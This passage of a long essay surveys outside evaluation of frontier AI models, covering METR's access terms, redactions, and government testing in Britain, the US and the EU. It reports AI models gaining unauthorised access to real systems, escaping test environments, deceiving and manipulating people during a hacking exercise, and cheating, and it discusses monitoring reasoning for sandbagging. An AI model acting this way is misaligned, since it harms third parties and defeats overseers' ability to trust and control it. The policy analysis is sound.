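METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. The conclusion therefore relied more on OpenAI's information than on METR's own measurement. If OpenAI had left out an unusually high score, METR would have had little chance of noticing.

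### OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5

In 2025, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, in which OpenAI attested that certain things were true. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), these attestations made METR more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. The monitoring, in which an AI read GPT-5's written reasoning, helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose and caught many cases of cheating.

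A model's reasoning is good evidence of its intentions only if the developer hasn't trained that reasoning to look innocent. The evaluator has to know how the developer trained the model, because a model that had learned to hide its intentions would produce clean transcripts too, however many the evaluator read. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it counted OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's reasoning among the company's reassuring practices.

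An attestation is weaker evidence than a document or an experiment, but it has some value. A specific false statement is riskier for a company than a vague reassurance, since an employee or a later investigation could expose it. Readers can't easily judge how specific OpenAI's answers were. According to Sato, a METR staff member, the public GPT-5 report left out details and exact language of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He said that none of this affected METR's conclusions. That may well be true, but the exact wording of an attestation matters. For instance, "we did not train against the reasoning" would be a much stronger claim than "we did not intend to".

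METR relied on similar information in November 2025, when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement. It reached this judgement partly because OpenAI had made no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture or training incentives, a fact that nobody could establish by querying the model.

Preparing information for an outsider can also help the developer. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff who were assembling transcripts requested by METR in August found a fourth incident in a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases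 as severe.

### The conditions attached to early access

METR has worked under very different terms, even with the same company:

| METR's work | Main evidence | Developer's control over publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Model with and without safeguards, raw reasoning, questionnaire answers | Approval by OpenAI's communications and legal staff | No change to conclusions or tone |
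| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview from Anthropic; ten business days of API access | Anthropic could review and edit the summary | METR approved the final text |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto and redaction | No redactions, no changed conclusions |
| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of access to staff and internal data | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

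Non-disclosure agreements, such as the one that covered the GPT-5.6 Sol test, prohibit an evaluator from revealing what the developer shares in confidence. METR could publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, but still warned that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

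Letting developers block evaluators' reports can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators examine 20 models and find serious problems in five, and developers block three of those five reports. The public would see 17 reports, two of them unfavourable, and conclude that about 12% of models have serious problems instead of 25%. If evaluators announced each evaluation before starting it, readers could at least count the missing reports.

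Letting a developer review drafts can soften an evaluator's criticism. The developer can ask for softer wording, or the evaluator can choose it in advance to avoid an argument. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote the first draft and approved Anthropic's edited version, which appeared in the company's own system card. Readers can't tell from that text who wrote which words. A contract could limit the developer to correcting errors and marking confidential passages, and leave the final wording to the evaluator. It also helps if the evaluator publishes what changed during review, as METR did in general terms for its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. A record of changes wouldn't reveal criticisms that the evaluator never wrote down.

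Redaction can remove the reasons for a conclusion while keeping the conclusion itself. A developer might also remove embarrassing evidence along with genuine secrets. One protection is to let an outsider compare the redacted and unredacted versions. METR did this in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and found the redactions justified on balance. Such checks are not yet routine. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

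METR now usually publishes a statement about redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot study of four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement lets readers know whether METR considers any of the redacted information important, though they still have to trust its judgement.

Payment gives an evaluator a reason to please the customer. METR can refuse payment from developers because it relies on donations. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Few evaluators have donations on that scale. For the others, a common fund that developers pay into but don't control would weaken the link between a favourable result and the next payment.

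Evaluators' wish to be invited back is harder to remove. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. The three without company involvement all cover Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. METR can criticise a model without permission once it is released, but needs an invitation to see it before then.

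METR has nevertheless published unwelcome results. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research. It criticised the sample size, question design and framing of the company's staff survey, and thought the argument overlooked a large speed-up in research before full automation. Three months later, Anthropic had METR staff working inside the company. This is encouraging, but METR is one of the best-known evaluators, and a company would attract attention by dropping it. A small university group has more reason to worry about losing access. Access agreements that cover several releases would help, since a developer couldn't then respond to one critical report by withholding the next model.

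### The October review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the conclusion was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

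The private version of Anthropic's report contained examples, missing from the public version, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, with no way to discover the mistake.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review and didn't. That is good evidence of its restraint in this case, but an evaluator shouldn't have to depend on that restraint. The review was also based only on the internal report, which better publication terms would not have changed. Jurkovic and colleagues called the review "relatively lightweight" for that reason. They could find weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning but would probably have missed a problem that the company had overlooked.

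The terms changed that month, when Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR staff. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over the team's risk analysis. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Deep access can end in a public report, as METR's three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring did.

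### The November assessment and what readers can check

METR's assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic drew on far more evidence than the October review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

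They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said they were substantially uncertain about this.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks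 than other developers' models.

Readers can use these figures to judge part of the argument, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they were meant to protect.

The hidden evidence doesn't seem to have settled the question for METR either. Its staff wouldn't have been surprised by any value from 1.3 to three, a range about as wide as the one from the different benchmark analyses. The two ranges measure different things, but the comparison fits METR's remark that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. This ambiguity makes the redactions more of a problem, because readers have to trust METR's interpretation of the evidence as well as its honesty in reporting it, and other researchers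 can't offer a different interpretation.

A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows more directly how a public version can differ from a private one. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic as less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

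The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and that Anthropic thought the true figure might be higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

### How far the reasons for confidentiality reach

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It said the November redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

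The first reason is strong for material such as a working method of bypassing a safeguard. It also supports limiting how many evaluators hold such material and checking how well they protect it. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. But this reason rarely justifies hiding a conclusion, a failure rate or the number of tests. An attacker gains much less from knowing that a monitoring system missed a tenth of incidents than from knowing which incidents it missed.

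Concern about accelerating rivals is harder to assess because it combines a public interest with a private one. If Anthropic has found a way to double its pace of progress, publishing the method could speed up less careful companies, and Anthropic would also lose its lead. Outsiders can't tell which of these reasons led to a particular redaction, and Anthropic, which benefits from the secrecy, decides what to redact. A referee with no stake in the company could read the disputed passages and rule on them.

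This reason doesn't explain the wording of the August report. In November, Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of about two, so it's hard to see why readers in August couldn't have learned that the company's own estimate was just below two and might be too low.

Charnock and colleagues also list reputational damage from "concerning model behaviours" among the risks that deeper access creates for a developer. This damage is a real harm to the company but a poor reason for secrecy, because one of the main purposes of outside evaluation is to inform the public about such behaviour.

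A dispute with the British Parliament raised the question of whether reasons against publication also apply to confidential disclosure. On 27 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* because the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

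The committee's chair replied the same day under the same title. Byrne (2026) recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that it didn't rule out showing the report to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. He seems right that the stated reason, which concerns what competitors might learn, doesn't rule this out. Anthropic could object that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, but that would be a reason to show the report to a few members in a secure room, with no copies to take away.

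### AEF-1 and proposals for independent audits

The AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard, AEF-1, sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations. One condition, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This sensibly links access to the claim being tested. Ordinary queries may be enough to check whether a model refuses harmful requests, but to check whether a company's monitoring works, an evaluator needs its logs or a chance to test the system.

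The word "sufficient" is too vague. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither AEF-1 nor the EU's code of practice specifies when an evaluator needs each form of access. A developer and an evaluator could therefore disagree about almost any request while both claimed to follow the standard. The access levels Charnock and colleagues propose would make such disputes easier to resolve.

*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and proposes independent audits, in which outsiders would use confidential information to check whether developers' safety and security claims are true and whether their practices meet relevant standards. The audits would cover the whole company, including its internal use of models. There would be four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The Frontier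 Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, is less ambitious. It describes third-party assessments as something that can complement internal ones "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when they are needed.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra argues that auditing is premature. Financial auditing has accepted rules for what a company must report and how to check it, but she writes that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could form their own views on the difficult scientific judgements and tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

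Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and METR's own report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face left out its prompts and code. But the November assessment, published six weeks after her essay, fell much further short of her standard.

Cotra wants companies to publish enough detail for competitors to copy their safety work, since sharing it privately is difficult both socially and legally. This partly conflicts with Anthropic's wish not to help competitors move faster. Descriptions of how a company monitors its agents mostly help others be safer, so developers could publish much more of them while keeping secret the training details that would mostly help competitors catch up. For training secrets that bear directly on risk, as in the November assessment, a confidential audit by several independent teams would at least show whether others interpret the ambiguous evidence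 as METR did.

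## Governments as testers and as gatekeepers

Private evaluators such as METR see an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Governments often rely on the same consent to test models themselves, but they can also pass laws and issue orders that require developers to admit testers or that determine who else may use or test a model.

The British government has so far tested models only by agreement. The European Union gained the power to demand access in August 2026. The United States also tested by agreement at first, but in the summer of 2026 its officials began approving customers for new models, and by September they had asked two companies to withhold their new models from British testers.

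### Testing by agreement

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) notes that developers give the institute early access voluntarily, and cites Bloomberg's description of it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The DeepMind memorandum, from December 2025, provides for joint publications and for sharing models, data and ideas with the institute. The memoranda aren't legally binding, so a developer can stop cooperating at any time.

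Despite that weak position, the institute has told the public a good deal, because it runs the same tests on several companies' models and publishes many of the results, as it did for Mythos Preview. It also published the results of its July 2026 hacking exercise, which reflected badly on its precautions and showed that government testers can cause harm, as a developer's own testers can. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the models created fake identities on the software site GitHub, manipulated people who maintain real software, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access. It is now building network controls and live monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier.

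The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

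Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do other research on them. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, which few private evaluators receive. Testing can take place in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. The announcement mentions no minimum testing time, no right to publish and no say over whether a model goes on sale.

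By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. That is far more than any private evaluator has published, but the announcement gives only the number. If CAISI finds a flaw and the developer quietly fixes it, the public is safer but doesn't learn about the flaw. The public may also not learn about flaws that the developer leaves unfixed.

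### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them and reduce their risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one accepted way to comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

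A company that signs promises to have qualified, independent outsiders test its model for systemic risks, in addition to testing the model itself. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model. The code allows two exceptions:

- The company can skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process.
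- It can also go ahead without outsiders if it looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

The exception for similar models is narrow, because the company has to show that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant capability tests. A new frontier model rarely meets that condition. The exception for a failed search is looser, because the company itself applies the code's criteria for who is qualified. Few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, so a company with high standards could honestly fail to find a qualified tester.

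Evaluators who are admitted should have access that suits the risk and the evaluation method. The code mentions versions with the fewest safeguards, and internal values such as activations and gradients, but only "as appropriate", and the company is the first to judge what is appropriate. The code also gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. This is not a fixed minimum, but the Commission can still measure a company against it.

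The code's signatories also promise that, after release, they will give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access and will not retaliate, legally or technically, against those who test and publish responsibly. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, although it seems to protect only evaluators the company has admitted.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

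Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require API access or deeper access, including to source code. It can make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access is enough to incur a fine.

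The power to appoint experts matters most for outside evaluation, because it lets someone other than the developer choose the tester. But these powers suit models already on the market. Companies don't need clearance before launching a model, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the European market. A company can also avoid the Commission's scrutiny of a model by not offering it in Europe.

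The Commission may soon formally use its powers for the first time. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that it planned to open investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission has little power over the testing stage, when these incidents happened.

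Before August, the Commission also relied on developers agreeing to give it access. PPC Land (2026) reports that on 1 June the Commission confirmed a deal with Anthropic for access to Mythos. Eleven days later, a US export order took effect, and the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its preview access. A developer's consent therefore does not guarantee access, because the developer's government can overrule it.

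### California and New York

American states have required less than the EU. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on disclosure and incident reports and doesn't require outside testing.

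Requiring developers to describe outside involvement makes it harder for them to hide an evaluation whose report they have blocked, even if the description leaves out the results.

### June 2026: a voluntary review and a compulsory order

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials to build a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with it to select "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or approval of new models. A May draft had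 allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press.

Under the order, the review of up to 30 days comes before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports usually describe it as coming before public release. The government could therefore have a model for a month, and the partners could then have it for an unspecified time, before anyone else could test it.

The order also gives NIST, CAISI's parent body, only a consulting role, a month after NIST described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact for testing. The threshold covers only hacking, so a model with alarming skill in biology but ordinary skill in hacking would fall outside it, though CAISI could still test it by agreement.

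Ten days later, the Commerce Department's export-control office sent Anthropic a binding directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality.

Many security experts thought the order had no factual basis. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes one of them, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. Stamos had reviewed Amazon's analysis of research on Fable 5 and found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also had. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud backer, so its analysis isn't neutral. But outsiders had no published government analysis to compare it with, and in the summer five Democratic senators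 were still asking the White House to explain the grounds for the restriction.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline until 1 July. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) points out that this order is odd. It makes sense if officials mainly wanted to know who the users were, rather than to rank the two products by danger.

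On the same day, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol, at the government's request, to customers the administration had approved. There were about 20, and OpenAI didn't name them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had co-written a bill on AI oversight, objected that the administration was deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." METR tested the model that month, so the limit didn't shut out every evaluator. But a university that wanted to test Sol during those 13 days had no published criteria to meet and no office to apply to.

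OpenAI and Anthropic described the June restrictions in public statements, so the main facts are well established, but the government's reasons are much less clear.

### July 2026: who sets the partner lists

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, when Fable 5 was already available again. On 17 July, CNBC reported that the government was now deciding which organisations could use new frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report, which relied on two unnamed people. They said the government had to approve the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme.

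The White House replied that participation was voluntary. It had taken a similar position in June, when it denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

The reply and the report could both be accurate, since a company may be free to stay out of the programme but have no final say over the list once it joins. Two unnamed sources would normally be weak evidence for such a significant claim, but the claim fits what OpenAI had confirmed about GPT-5.6, and the June order provides for choosing partners jointly. Officials probably had at least an informal veto. It is not known how often they used it or whether they ever rejected an evaluator.

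Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that the arrangement amounts to soft compliance. She argued that once the White House decides a model is a security risk, the company cannot realistically refuse. The events of June support her argument, since OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government had in effect taken a competitor's best models off the market.

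### August 2026: a framework that only companies have seen

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August an unnamed White House official said it was complete. The order classifies the test for hacking ability but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as explaining that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

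Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia went to Washington the next day to review the White House's framework for evaluating AI models. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the same on 10 September, as did Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, on 13 October.

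What the public knows about the contents therefore comes mostly from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meeting. According to Nolan's sources and the earlier reports she cites:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either condition.
- Companies should submit a version as close as possible to the one they will launch.
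- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own employees have only limited use of it.
- Several officials share the review, and no single agency runs it.

Two of these terms would improve the tests. With a nearly finished version, evaluators would not have to wonder whether results from an early checkpoint still apply. Limiting employees' use of the model would address risks from internal deployment, which a review before public release otherwise misses. However, a pause at the end would add little safety if the company had already used the model internally for months.

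The framework also leaves out models whose weights anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported this on 5 August in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting. Outsiders can test open models without permission, so they need less help from the government. But nobody can withdraw such a model once it is out, which makes a check before release more valuable than for a model behind an API. The exemption is easier to defend on practical grounds, since a voluntary American scheme cannot compel the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open models to take part.

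Some smaller companies that develop open models fear that customers will prefer closed ones that look government-approved. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. But the White House did include developers of open models in a group it set up in July to share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

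### The British institute loses access and regains it

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only. The *Financial Times* then reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the British institute before release. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the exclusion.

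Anthropic had announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to widen access to partners in the US and abroad. An allied government had no access to the model, although it had more staff and a longer series of comparable tests than METR, a private American organisation that had ten business days with it.

The likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior administration official told Politico that the office made the request because "they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI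 each declined to comment to one of the two outlets, and the White House didn't reply. Both officials were unnamed, but confirmation from both governments makes the request fairly certain.

The policy may not have applied to every model. The institute had tested GPT-5.5's safeguards in April and briefly examined Fable 5's before its launch in June, so either the rule was newer than the official implied or officials had not enforced it. It is also uncertain whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request, since Politico wrote only that the company appeared to have agreed so far.

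Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the administration's stated aim was to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. This is a sensible reason to delay a wide release, because if a model can find unknown flaws in American networks, every extra user adds some risk until someone fixes them. It is a weaker reason to exclude one allied institute whose job is to find such dangers and report them to the developer.

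On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that companies could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) and cited no other source for it. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions.

The institute later provided better evidence by publishing results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November. The institute could have received that version after the launch, but early access is more likely. Nothing public shows how long the institute had, or whether American officials had to finish first.

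### What government testing adds, and what it costs

The most obvious advantage of government testers is security clearance. To judge whether a model's advice about a nuclear or biological weapon would work, a tester has to know the right answer, and some of those answers are state secrets. CAISI can test in classified settings with experts from several agencies, which a university can't do. A government can also keep asking questions when a developer would rather stop answering, at least where it has legal power. The European Commission, unlike METR, doesn't have to consider whether harsh criticism will keep it from being invited back.

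The first advantage requires secrecy, but much of the American secrecy goes beyond what clearance requires. Test questions about weapons or unpatched software should stay secret, but a description of who can become a trusted partner wouldn't help an attacker. Without that description, a rejected evaluator can't tell whether the problem was its security, its skill or its opinions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger rules, made a similar point about the framework in a post that Nolan quotes: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

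Unpublished criteria also leave room for political choices. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and relations between its chief executive and the administration were poor. No public evidence shows that this influenced the export order in June. But within two weeks the government gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request, and outsiders have no published standard for checking whether the models justified the difference. Trahan's FRONTIER Act would move oversight to a civilian agency. That would make the criteria easier to question, though a civilian agency can also be partisan.

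The loss of comparison between countries is easier to overlook. In a hypothetical case where one institute has a 60% chance of finding a certain flaw, adding a second institute with the same chance, working independently, would cut the chance of missing it from 40% to 16%. The real gain would be smaller, since government testers share methods and would tend to miss the same flaws. A second institute also provides a check on the first. If CAISI privately judged a model safe and the British institute published results that suggested otherwise, people would know to ask why. Excluding the British institute from even one model also breaks a series of results that lets outsiders compare new models with old ones.

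Testing in sequence makes such exclusions more likely. If American officials take their full 30 days and the British institute then gets 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, the two reviews take about 58 days, nearly as long as the wait between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. A company in a hurry would be tempted to drop the second review. If both institutes tested at once, they would finish within 30 days, and the Americans could still warn the company about anything urgent as soon as they found it.

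On 30 September, less than a week after the report about the British institute, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined the White House in a commitment that included independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no mechanism to enforce the commitment, which Trump called "morally binding". Its value to outside evaluators depends on who may choose the auditors and whether the government would let a company pick a foreign one.

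## The developers' case for holding a model back

Officials imposed some of the restrictions of 2026, but developers have been holding models back on their own initiative since GPT-2. Their reasons amount to an argument with six premises:

1. The model could do serious harm in the wrong hands.
2. Bad actors could not soon do the same by other means.
3. The people admitted first reduce the harm.
4. The people kept out stay out.
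5. The delay costs less than it saves.
6. Access widens once the model and its safeguards meet stated conditions.

Therefore, the developer should hold the model back at first and then widen access in stages. The cases of GPT-2, GPT-3 and Claude Mythos Preview support different premises, and none supports all six.

### Serious harm in the wrong hands

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named four uses of GPT-2 that the company feared: misleading news, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing. Outside research showed that the model could do some of this. Solaiman and colleagues report that when Cornell researchers picked the most readable fake news stories from the two largest versions, people found them credible about 75% of the time, similar to the rate for real *New York Times* articles. A team at the Middlebury Institute retrained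 GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and got text consistent with each ideology.

OpenAI monitored public forums for nine months and saw no direct misuse. Some people discussed misuse, apparently because of the press coverage, but they showed little technical understanding and had mostly lost interest by mid-May. This is decent evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about skilled groups, which OpenAI admitted it could hardly observe. Several governments had experimented with language models of this kind.

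Critics objected that OpenAI had offered too little evidence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. Others pointed out that society had survived Photoshop. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued in reply that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. That was a fair reason for caution in February 2019, but it looked weaker by November because the smaller versions had been public for months without visible damage.

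The case for holding back Mythos Preview was much stronger. Anthropic cited the model's large increase in capabilities as its reason for not making it generally available. At launch, Anthropic said that the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. By late May, security firms (and in a few cases Anthropic itself) had assessed 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating.

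An attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working attack. In Anthropic's test on known Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview did so in 70.8% of trials and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected company. But many companies are poorly protected, which is enough to support the first premise.

### Whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere

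OpenAI conceded in its first announcement that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit who did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. This approach partly worked. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI initially kept back the larger versions of GROVER, a similar model, according to OpenAI's six-month review.

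Students at Brown University published a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-2 in August 2019, partly to show that it was feasible. OpenAI withheld its own largest version until November, but after the students' release this protected very little. Solaiman and colleagues accepted the point, writing that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could replicate the results.

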